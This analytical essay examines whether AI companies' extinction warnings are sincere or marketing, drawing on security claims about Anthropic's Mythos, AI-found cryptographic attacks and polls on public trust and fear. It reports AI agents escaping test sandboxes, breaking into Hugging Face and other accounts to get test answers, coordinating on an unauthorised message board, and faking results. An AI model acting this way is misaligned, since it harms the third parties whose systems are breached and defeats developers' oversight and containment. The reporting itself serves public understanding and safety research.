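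Anthropic's partners were mostly impressed. Mozilla thought Mythos was as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. These companies are well informed because they know their own software, but they weren't disinterested. They had free credits from Anthropic, and Palo Alto Networks sells security products.

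Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program that much other software relies on. When Mythos examined curl, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and Stenberg concluded that the hype had been mainly marketing. But curl was a hard test, because it is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world and other AI tools had already searched it. The result may reflect how good the older tools were more than any weakness in Mythos.

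Stenberg has since published a more detailed count in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, which describes how he and his colleagues judged 45 supposed vulnerabilities that an Anthropic scanning service sent curl in November 2026. The service doesn't disclose exactly which model it uses.

| Verdict of curl's developers | Reports |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug, but no security risk | 36 |
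| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong (the suggested fix would have created the flaw it described) | 1 |

So 41 of the 45 reports identified something worth fixing, but most used too alarming a label for it. Part of the gap exists because curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Still, curl's developers agreed with the severity rating from Anthropic's service on only four of the 45 reports (9%), while Anthropic had reported 89% agreement in April. The two figures cover different software and probably flaws of different severity. It also matters that the April reviewers worked for Anthropic and curl's developers didn't.

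Reporters struggled to reach a single verdict on all this. In May, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quoted someone with early access who said that Mythos found more flaws than earlier models did, and from simpler instructions. That lowers the skill an attacker needs, which fits poorly with the headline's claim that the fears are overstated.

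### The break-ins of summer 2026

People could learn of the break-in at Hugging Face without trusting an AI developer, because the victim announced it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, says that an autonomous AI system had got into part of the company's infrastructure, taken several credentials and reached a limited set of internal datasets. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack but didn't know which model was responsible. It thought the attacker might have used an openly available model, or a commercial one whose safeguards had been bypassed.

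The capability claim was therefore public before anyone outside OpenAI could have known it concerned OpenAI. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) explained that the attack was new because earlier attackers had used AI for individual tasks, while this one had used it from start to finish.

Hugging Face had interests of its own. It is closely associated with open models, and it reported that the safeguards on commercial models blocked its investigation, so it used an open model instead, which is good publicity for open models. But a company that stores other people's data has little to gain by inventing a failure of its own security, and Hugging Face apologised to its users for the disruption.

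On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that several of its models had been taking a test of hacking ability, with their usual safeguards reduced, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The models found a way onto the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quoted OpenAI's description of the models as "hyperfocused" on the test.

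Hugging Face could show that somebody had broken in and how far the intruder had got, but not why. OpenAI held the records of what its models were doing before they reached Hugging Face, so the explanation, which most concerns people who fear AI with unintended goals, still came from the developer.

OpenAI did release more over the following weeks, some of it unflattering. A week later it disclosed that during the incident its models had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. It then allowed two investigators from the research group METR and one from Redwood Research to spend a total of six days on its premises. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) carries their report, which says that the models had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised shared message board. The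 investigators also said that, apart from the redactions they pointed out, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Although the visit was short and needed OpenAI's permission, the public learned from it about the message board, which OpenAI's own account had not mentioned.

Other developers reported similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed four between 30 July and 9 September. It had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. In its September assessment, Anthropic blamed the models as well as the mistake, because the models had discounted evidence that they were attacking real systems. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

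METR has recorded 44 cases of misbehaviour by the leading companies' AI agents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents escaped from their tests, while others faked results or did things their users hadn't wanted. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigations of the worst cases. It also wants them to be able to run the models and analyse the training data, so they can study the cause of an incident as well as the damage.

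Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* that experts called the break-in a wake-up call. Some critics, including Marx, still saw such stories as publicity. OpenAI's wording partly supports this complaint, since the company called the break-in "unprecedented" and said it involved "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities".

OpenAI could also have described the event less flatteringly, as its own failure to contain a dangerous test after reducing the safeguards. Newport blames that failure. His version is compatible with OpenAI's, but it makes the models sound less remarkable and the company more careless. After July, people argued about that difference in emphasis, because Hugging Face's logs had made it very hard to claim that the break-in was fiction.

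### Attacks on cryptography

A new attack on a cryptographic scheme is mostly mathematics, so specialists can check it without having access to the model that found it or trusting the company that owns the model.

In July 2026, Anthropic published results that skeptics could check. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used Mythos Preview to find a better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and was not in general use. A second attack worked on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for keeping data secret. Anthropic said that neither attack affected any system in operation.

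The Hacker News (2026) reports that the expected work of recovering a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. For the next version, the estimate fell from 2¹⁵⁰ steps to 2¹⁰⁸, which is still far too many for any computer.

Anthropic sent its attack on HAWK to the scheme's designers in June, so they had time to study it before it became public. They withdrew HAWK 17 hours after the public release, according to the newsletter Qtonic Quantum. The scheme had survived two rounds of expert review, and its designers had strong reason to look for a mistake in Anthropic's work. Their withdrawal is therefore much better evidence that the attack works than praise from an Anthropic partner would have been.

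Some journalists still wondered how much of Anthropic's account was marketing. The question was reasonable. HAWK's designers could confirm that the attack worked, but only Anthropic had the records needed to check its claim that Mythos Preview had developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours.

The results Anthropic published on 30 November concerned more important targets. An unreleased Claude model had produced four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main US standards for cryptography that resists quantum computers. One paper described a new attack, which would need a quantum computer, on certain lattice problems. A computer had checked the proofs step by step in Lean, a programming language for mathematics.

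A panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group soon concluded that the attack did not break either ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the two US standards. It also expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards. On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST, said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

The specialists took the result seriously without accepting the most alarming interpretation. Although a computer had checked the proofs, they were still needed to judge whether the theorem threatened practical security, such as that of bank accounts, because Lean can only confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions. Anthropic's selection of papers also fits poorly with an attempt to spread fear, since the other three supported the security of some lattice systems.

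### Whether the sceptics relented

The cases differ in how soon outsiders could check a claim, and in how much remained out of their reach afterwards.

| Case | First to hold the evidence | First outside check | What outsiders still could not check well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | Partners' studies and five rebuilt models, within about six months | Little, once the full model was public |
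| Claude Mythos | Anthropic, then organisations it chose | UK government tests, within weeks | How often its unfiltered reports were wrong |
| Hugging Face break-in | Hugging Face and OpenAI, separately | Hugging Face's report, five days before OpenAI's | Why the models did it |
| HAWK | Anthropic, then HAWK's designers | The designers' own review, before publication | How much of the work the AI did |
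| Lattice results | Anthropic | The expert panel, within days | How much of the work the AI did |

As the evidence spread, doubts about Mythos became more specific. In April critics were asking whether its abilities were real. By June the better question was whether an older model could have found the same flaws on the same budget. Stenberg was no less sceptical after he had results from his own code. Independent evidence seems to make people's doubts more accurate, which sometimes means they believe the company less.

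AI also improved greatly between 2019 and 2026, so sceptics might have softened their views even if the companies had shared no evidence. This objection is weaker in the Mythos case because the argument changed within about two months, although the model improved a little in that time.

Outside checks gave much less evidence about motive. The UK government's tests showed that Mythos could attack a simulated network, but not why Anthropic had restricted it. A person who already thought Anthropic was using a real danger to sell its products could read all of these results without changing her mind.

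The checks also covered only small-scale harms. Investigators could examine a stolen credential or a broken signature scheme, but they have nothing comparable to examine when the warning is about extinction. These cases are good evidence of what AI can do and how it behaves when nobody intends it to break the rules, but concluding from them that AI could cause a catastrophe still depends on argument.

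*The genAI Safety Cry-Wolf Problem*, by the blogger cablepull, proposes that public bodies such as NIST and the UK's AI Security Institute keep a team ready to test any company's alarming claim. The team would give a first result in days and a fuller one in weeks, before the company's version becomes the accepted one. Cryptographers came close to that speed in November because they could test the attack against published standards and read the proofs themselves. But testers could examine Mythos only if Anthropic gave them access to the model.

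## What polls show about distrust of AI companies and fear of AI

The people who distrust AI companies most should be the least worried about AI if distrust leads them to dismiss warnings, and the most worried if it makes them more afraid of what the companies might build.

In September 2026, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These are separate totals, so they don't show whether the concerned people were also the distrustful ones. All three patterns in the table would produce these totals, so they don't favour the second prediction, although at first they appear to.

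| How the answers might go together | Concerned, among the 74% with little or no trust | Concerned, among everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Distrustful people are less concerned, as far as the totals allow | 64% | 100% |
| There is no connection | 73% | 73% |
| Distrustful people are more concerned, as far as the totals allow | 99% | 0% |

Even in the first row, nearly two-thirds of distrustful people are concerned, which fits poorly with the idea that distrustful people dismiss the danger. At least 47% of Americans must have been both distrustful and concerned, because with any smaller overlap the two groups would add up to more than 100% of Americans. To learn whether distrustful people worry more or less than others, we need a cross-tabulation, which splits the answers to one question by the answers to another.

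The 73% also probably includes people with different dangers in mind. When the pollsters asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Distrust of a company's leaders is a more obvious reason to fear human misuse of AI than to fear AI agents acting on their own.

### Distrust and fear in the same people

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans who trusted AI companies less tended to see more risk from AI. In a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 adults, the correlation between trust and perceived risk was −0.39. If both attitudes follow a bell curve, about 63% of the less trusting half of the public is in the more worried half, compared with 37% of the more trusting half.

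This is the opposite of what we would see if distrust generally led people to dismiss AI risk. However, the survey's measure of risk averaged people's agreement, from 1 to 7, with four statements about harm from AI. The statement that AI is likely to cause human extinction got the lowest average (3.86), and the statement that AI may harm future generations got the highest (5.07). The correlation is therefore with fear of AI in general, and it could be weaker for fear of extinction alone.

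A more serious problem with the measure of trust is that one of its three questions asked whether people trusted the creators of an AI to control all its current and future versions. Anyone who fears that AI will escape human control should answer no, even if they think the companies are honest. Part of the correlation therefore comes from the questions themselves.

People who distrusted the companies also tended to distrust governments and AI itself, and distrust of either was associated with seeing more risk. The published correlations imply that, among people with the same trust in AI technology, the correlation between trust in companies and perceived risk shrinks to about −0.15. Much of the pattern may come from a general wariness of AI, with the companies' reputation adding only a little.

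Bullock and colleagues also examined support for slowing AI development and for banning the most advanced systems. They used regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while others stay fixed. People one standard deviation more trusting of the companies were 0.27 standard deviations less supportive of slowing AI and 0.11 less supportive of bans. When the researchers added perceived risk to the regression, the difference for slowing AI fell to 0.14 and the difference for bans was no longer distinguishable from zero. Perceived risk was much more strongly associated with support for both policies (0.49 for slowing AI and 0.59 for bans).

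That is what we would expect if distrust makes people more afraid and fear makes them want bans. But fear could also come first, since someone who thinks a product might kill people has good reason to distrust whoever is selling it. The researchers say they can't use their data to test what causes what. The survey is also three years old, so it can't show how people reacted when the heads of the same companies called for a slowdown in 2026.

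By contrast, people who trusted governments more were more likely to support both measures, after allowing for their trust in the companies. This could limit how much campaigners gain from anger at AI companies, because the same people often distrust regulators too. In May 2026, about two-thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would ensure that AI was used appropriately, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*.

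### Whether the public thinks the warnings are sincere

In a poll for Politico, Public First asked 2,064 American adults about the motives behind warnings of AI risk. The poll ran from 13 to 15 September 2026, days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. About half thought AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, and 26% thought such statements were marketing to make AI products seem more powerful or important, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

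Quinnipiac found two weeks later that only 24% of Americans had some or a lot of trust in AI leaders, so distrust of these leaders is much more common than the view that their warnings are marketing. If both polls are roughly right, at least a quarter of the public distrusts AI leaders but thinks they mean what they say about extinction. These views are compatible, because someone can sincerely believe a technology is dangerous and still develop it recklessly.

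In the same poll, 17% said it was almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. These add up to the 63% in the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that another 22% saw a very small risk or none. He concludes that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying".

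He may be right, but these totals don't prove it. Many people could have feared AI before any executive mentioned extinction. The totals are also consistent with everyone who blamed marketing seeing at least a moderate risk, or with none of them seeing one. It would be most useful to compare the fears of that 26% with those of the half who think the leaders are sincere, but news reports of the poll don't give those figures.

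The two answers also fit badly with Serazio's milder view that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising. Someone who agrees with him could reasonably have picked either answer.

Other polls suggest people's opinions of the companies are mixed. CBS News (2026) asked in May what AI companies were trying to achieve by encouraging people to use AI. Seventy-eight percent said the companies wanted more power for themselves, and the same share said the companies wanted to replace human workers. But 71% said the companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances, so at least 49% thought they wanted both power and scientific progress.

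People can accept Elon Musk's warnings about AI without trusting him. In spring 2026, Slingshot Strategies conducted what it calls a focus poll, which collects answers in people's own words from a national sample (Slingshot Strategies, *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words*, 2026). It quoted Musk's claim that AI is an existential risk and more dangerous than nuclear warheads, and asked whether people trusted him to manage the risks. The warnings made an impression on many of them, but a majority didn't trust Musk to manage the danger (Slingshot Strategies, *Focus Poll*, 2026). Several brought up, without prompting, the contradiction of warning about AI while building it. The question was about Musk's fitness to manage the risk, so the poll doesn't measure how many people thought his warning was true.

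### How trust and fear have changed

Polls about extinction are hard to compare over time because pollsters word the question so differently. The surveys reported by YouGov (2025) and in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) produced much lower figures than Politico's.

| Survey | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, August 2025 | AI is one of the likeliest causes of human extinction (choosing up to three) | 16% |
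| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | AI is likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| Jain, May and June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico, September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The 53% and the 63% do not establish a ten-point rise in a year. Politico's question was easier to say yes to, because a risk can be moderate without being likely. Reading the table as a trend would also require explaining why belief in extinction halved by June and then more than doubled by September.

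Questions that pollsters repeat word for word are better evidence. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose for two years, then fell from 31% to 27%. Adults under 30 changed most on both questions. Their trust fell from 30% to 20% in a year, while the share who saw more harm than good rose from 36% to 47%.

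Worry rose when trust fell, and it rose fastest in the group that lost the most trust. This supports the prediction that distrust raises concern, although news about jobs could have caused both changes in young people. Worry also didn't always follow trust, since the public was about as likely to say AI does more harm than good in 2026 as in 2023, even though it trusted businesses somewhat more in 2026. Gallup's questions cover any business that uses AI and any kind of harm, so they are only indirect evidence about frontier developers and extinction.

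The alarming events of summer 2026 seem to have had little effect on Americans' overall opinion of AI. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Quinnipiac put the figure at 53% in September, after the break-in at Hugging Face and the executives' calls for a slowdown. People may not have thought that either event had much to do with their daily lives.

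Hostility to the industry can also grow without any change in how much harm people expect from AI. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same 1,241 people in late winter and early summer. Opposition to new data centres in their own areas rose from 49% to 61%. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, a difference small enough to be chance.

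By autumn, most Americans wanted AI companies to go more slowly. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most people worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

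### The split between liberals and conservatives

Liberals account for much of the growth in fear that AI will end humanity. The share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

Trust also differs by party, with Republicans both more trusting of businesses that use AI and less worried about its pace. Gallup found that Republicans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly more than any other political group did, even after their trust fell from 41% to 35% in 2026. About half of Republicans told the Associated Press and NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with about three-quarters of Democrats.

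Party loyalty alone could explain why Republicans are less worried, regardless of whether they trust AI executives such as Sam Altman. President Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk and opposed a slowdown, and voters often adopt the positions of politicians they support.

The split may be quite new. In October 2025, the website Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no significant effect on people's overall concern about AI, and that demographic factors together explained only 8% of the variation. But its measure combined 16 worries, so a split over extinction might not have shown up. When YouGov asked in 2026 about any technology ending the human race, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned, a much smaller gap than the one between liberals and conservatives over AI.

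A question's wording can even reverse the partisan gap. In the August 2025 survey that let people name up to three likely causes of extinction, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI. But 56% of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, which left Democrats with fewer choices for other causes, so the result probably doesn't mean Republicans were more afraid of AI.

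Concern among conservatives barely changed over three years of warnings without a catastrophe, whereas a cry-wolf effect should have reduced it. New alarms might have offset any fatigue, but nothing in the poll suggests that large numbers of people have stopped worrying.

### Doubts about what AI can do

Doubt about the technology itself should reduce fear of extinction more than the distrust of companies discussed so far, and many Americans have such doubts. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adults in spring how AI compared with professionals in various jobs, and how it would compare in ten years.

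| Task | AI is better than professionals now | AI will be better in a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% |

The public apparently expects AI to improve very little in the next ten years, except in diagnosis. This fits Todd's finding that the general public was among the groups that most underestimated AI progress, and it is hard to reconcile with a belief that superintelligence is approaching.

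Yet 46% of the same sample thought AI's effects on society would be negative, and 31% thought positive. Asked to pick any words that described their feelings about advances in AI, 47% chose "concerned" and 38% "skeptical". Some people must therefore expect AI to do harm without becoming much more capable than it is now. They may be thinking of lost jobs or fake videos, and could be very worried about AI while finding talk of extinction silly.

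*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a Bryson Gillette survey of 2,000 adults, included a 16-question quiz about what AI can already do. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, published the survey that autumn. Among high scorers, 79% thought that possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. High scorers were also more likely to expect that somebody would develop it (77% compared with 54%).

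People who thought superhuman AI less likely were also less concerned about its dangers, as we would expect if doubt about capability reduces concern. Trust in the companies was again associated with lower concern. When asked who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, low scorers chose technology companies first, while high scorers preferred international scientific organisations. A quarter of the high scorers said they would trust nobody for guidance on AI safety.

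The quiz is an imperfect measure of doubt because it included things AI can't do, such as feeling genuine emotions, so some people scored low by overestimating AI. High scorers were also more likely to accept arguments in favour of advanced AI. For example, 91% of them thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts, compared with 68% of low scorers. So some of the difference over extinction may mean only that low scorers had fewer firm opinions. People who called themselves experts or frequently used AI tended to have views like those of low scorers, so people who think they know a lot about AI seem to hold different opinions from people who do well on the quiz.

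Using AI is not consistently linked to fear of it. In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. But in summer 2026, the Annenberg survey found that 54% of non-users expected AI's overall impact on the country to be negative, compared with 29% of heavy users. The two surveys asked different questions, and people who often used AI in early 2023 were an unusual group. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all Americans. If harmless daily use makes people feel safe, the effect must be fairly small.

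### What people say when they reject the warning

In 2023, researchers asked people who disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk from AI to explain why. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorted the answers of 342 people into themes, and an answer could fit more than one.

| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
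| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Company hype isn't among the themes. If many people had dismissed the statement as advertising, the researchers would presumably have needed a category for it. Doubt about AI's capability was much more common. At least a fifth of the group thought AI wasn't dangerous yet or wasn't capable of harm, and one person complained that Siri couldn't reliably take down text messages. Another seemed to have become skeptical after past false alarms, having written a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later".

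The survey questions were about the content of the statement, so respondents had little reason to discuss who had signed it. They were volunteers on a research website, with an average age of about 34, and Rethink Priorities warns that people don't always know their real reasons for an opinion. The theory that the warnings are marketing has also had three more years to spread. Even so, Politico's 26% doesn't show that more people now reject the warnings because of that theory, since some of that group may think the danger is real.

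Many of the people who said other priorities mattered more objected to the statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. One called the comparison "a little extreme", which doesn't imply that AI is harmless. Some of them might still support regulating AI.

### Believing the warning without acting on it

The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026, suggests that even people who believe the warning often don't make AI a top priority. While 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Of all respondents, 25% thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

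That leaves only about 2% of voters who both ranked AI highly and thought extinction was likely. They make up about a third of those who ranked AI highly, not much more than the 27% of all voters who thought extinction was likely, though rounding makes this comparison rough. The rest must have had other reasons for ranking AI highly, perhaps jobs or data centres.

The claim in the headline of Jain's article that these voters "don't care" goes too far. A voter who can pick only two issues may choose the cost of living and health care and still care a great deal about AI. People can also think extinction is likely but expect it long after the next election, or see nothing a politician could do about it.

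Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks voters will see the danger as theoretical until it affects their own lives, and that their opinions could then change quickly. He compares it to abortion in 2022, when polls didn't show how badly the end of Roe v. Wade would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court had overturned it. The poll predates the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation, so AI may have become a higher priority since. But if belief in extinction is still so weakly related to how people rank AI as an issue, convincing sceptics that the warnings are sincere would not be enough to make AI a major election issue.

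## What experiments show about messengers and messages

Polls can show that people who distrust AI companies also tend to fear AI, but not whether a warning is less persuasive because of who gives it. To find that out, researchers have to change the speaker and measure how responses change. Engagious, a firm that tests messages on focus groups, came close to doing this, partly by luck, in the summer of 2026.

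Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of tests with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about what they were hearing. The script for the first round, held on 28 and 29 July, argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

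Over the next two weeks, more details came out about how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Engagious replaced the three executives in its script with the story of the break-in. Most participants in the August groups hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that people no longer saw talk of future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

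Conservatives may have rejected the July warning because they were less worried about AI to begin with, rather than because they distrusted the executives. Engagious replaced the executives' testimony with an event instead of just changing the speakers, so conservatives might have been just as unmoved by three university professors. Republicans are also more trusting of businesses that use AI, so if distrust of companies were the main obstacle, liberals should have been harder to convince.

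The study has other weaknesses. Focus groups are small, and Engagious reports neither the number of participants nor their scores. It didn't randomly assign people to the two scripts, and the August groups met after several more weeks of news about AI. Engagious also made other changes to the script, replacing the complaint that AI makes people dumber with the complaint that it is dehumanizing, which scored much better. The new script also included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and participants responded by naming films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Some of the improvement may have come from this admission, since acknowledging an objection can make a speaker sound more honest.

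The groups also heard an optimistic script about AI, and they didn't believe many of its promises about health, longevity, food and the economy. People who reject optimistic claims about AI seem able to take its dangers seriously if they hear about something that has already happened. In July, participants supported all six proposed policies, including a "kill switch" and mandatory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The executives' warning didn't persuade conservatives, but it didn't reduce their support for the policies either.

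### Changing only the speaker

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran a much better controlled test of the speaker's effect, though on a different subject. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups. Four groups read a short text, from either a scientist or a news outlet, that described AI as either a way to save energy or a heavy user of it. The fifth read nothing.

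Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The group that read nothing averaged 8.5. The negative text lowered the rating by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and 30.4 when it came from the news. The positive text raised it by 20.4 and 20.7 points, respectively. Brodeur and colleagues measured many outcomes, and the speaker made a significant difference to only one, how much people wanted a fridge with AI in it. With that many comparisons, one such result could easily be due to chance.

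In this experiment, the content of the message mattered a great deal and the speaker hardly at all. But neither speaker was selling AI, and both versions had a scientist's authority behind them, because the news outlet was reporting scientists' findings. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people would have reacted to an AI company. The speaker also matters less on this subject than in a warning of extinction, because people can picture a data centre using electricity, but few can judge for themselves whether a future AI could escape human control.

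Another set of tests did use warnings of extinction, some featuring famous speakers. Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes ten surveys that Alexia Georgiadis carried out for the Observatory, which campaigns to reduce such risks. In each survey, 50 Americans or 50 Dutch people watched or read one media item, such as a video of Elon Musk's "last warning", a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's fears, or an article from Vox, Salon or the Dutch newspaper Trouw. In its headline, Salon asked why we are entrusting AI to tech CEOs.

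Participants named three events that might cause human extinction within a century and estimated the chance that AI would, both before and after seeing an item about AI risk. Their average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Between 26% and 64% of participants, depending on the item, ranked AI higher on their list afterwards or added it.

The surveys don't isolate the effect of the speaker, because the items also differed in length, format and argument. For example, videos raised the estimates more than articles did, but both videos featured world-famous men. The surveys also had no control group, and people who answer the same question twice within a few minutes, with a warning in between, can guess what the researcher hopes to see. The count of people who moved AI up their lists treated anyone who moved it down as showing no effect. If some people's answers vary at random, that count includes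 the random rises without subtracting the random falls.

The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for surveys. A commenter on the *Paper summary* warned that 74% of Prolific's unadjusted American pool had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The executives failed to persuade the conservatives in the Engagious groups, so a sample with few conservatives could make warnings from executives look more effective than they are.

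People also know more about the subject now. In the early surveys, more than 90% of respondents didn't mention AI when asked what might cause extinction. Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* later found that about a quarter of Americans mentioned it. People would learn less today from an item that was news to most of its audience in early 2023.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

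Emily Bender has complained since at least 2023 that the warnings are a distraction. That year, she and Alex Hanna urged readers of Scientific American to focus on real harms instead of "end-of-humanity hype".

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, on whether such warnings distract individual readers from the harms AI already causes. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in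 style wouldn't affect the answers.

The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

| Statement that people rated | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harms | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | Not asked | +0.25* |
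| AI can cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Present harms are likely within ten years | 1 to 10 | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Present harms would have a large impact | 1 to 10 | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If anything, it also made them think AI was more capable of causing present harms. Only the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment favours the critics, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. The third experiment, which had more participants, didn't reproduce that fall. The published figures imply that it could rule out a fall of more than about 0.2 points.

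People thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely, whichever headlines they read. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Gilardi's conclusion that the public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'". The researchers don't seem to have been trying to help people who warn of extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, by a commentator who takes the danger of extinction seriously, complains that Hoes called it "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result.

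*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that institutions could still be distracted even if readers aren't. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI leave documented harms less visible. A few headlines are also much less exposure than years of news coverage.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes a version of the charge that no survey of readers could test. In this version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, which then distract from present harms. The paper questions both steps, because ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear, and more investment wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from dealing with present harms. Whether or not this version is right, critics can no longer easily claim that the warnings make ordinary readers indifferent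 to AI's present harms.

### Extinction against jobs and children

Even if warnings of extinction don't distract people, they may do little to persuade them to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages.

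Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about extinction came last overall, and last or second-last in most demographic groups. They did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, coming fourth.

The method forces people to choose, which stops them from calling every message important. But it only ranks messages against one another, so a message can come last and still persuade people. Participants said which messages would move them to act, but the researchers didn't observe whether anyone did. In the team's focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

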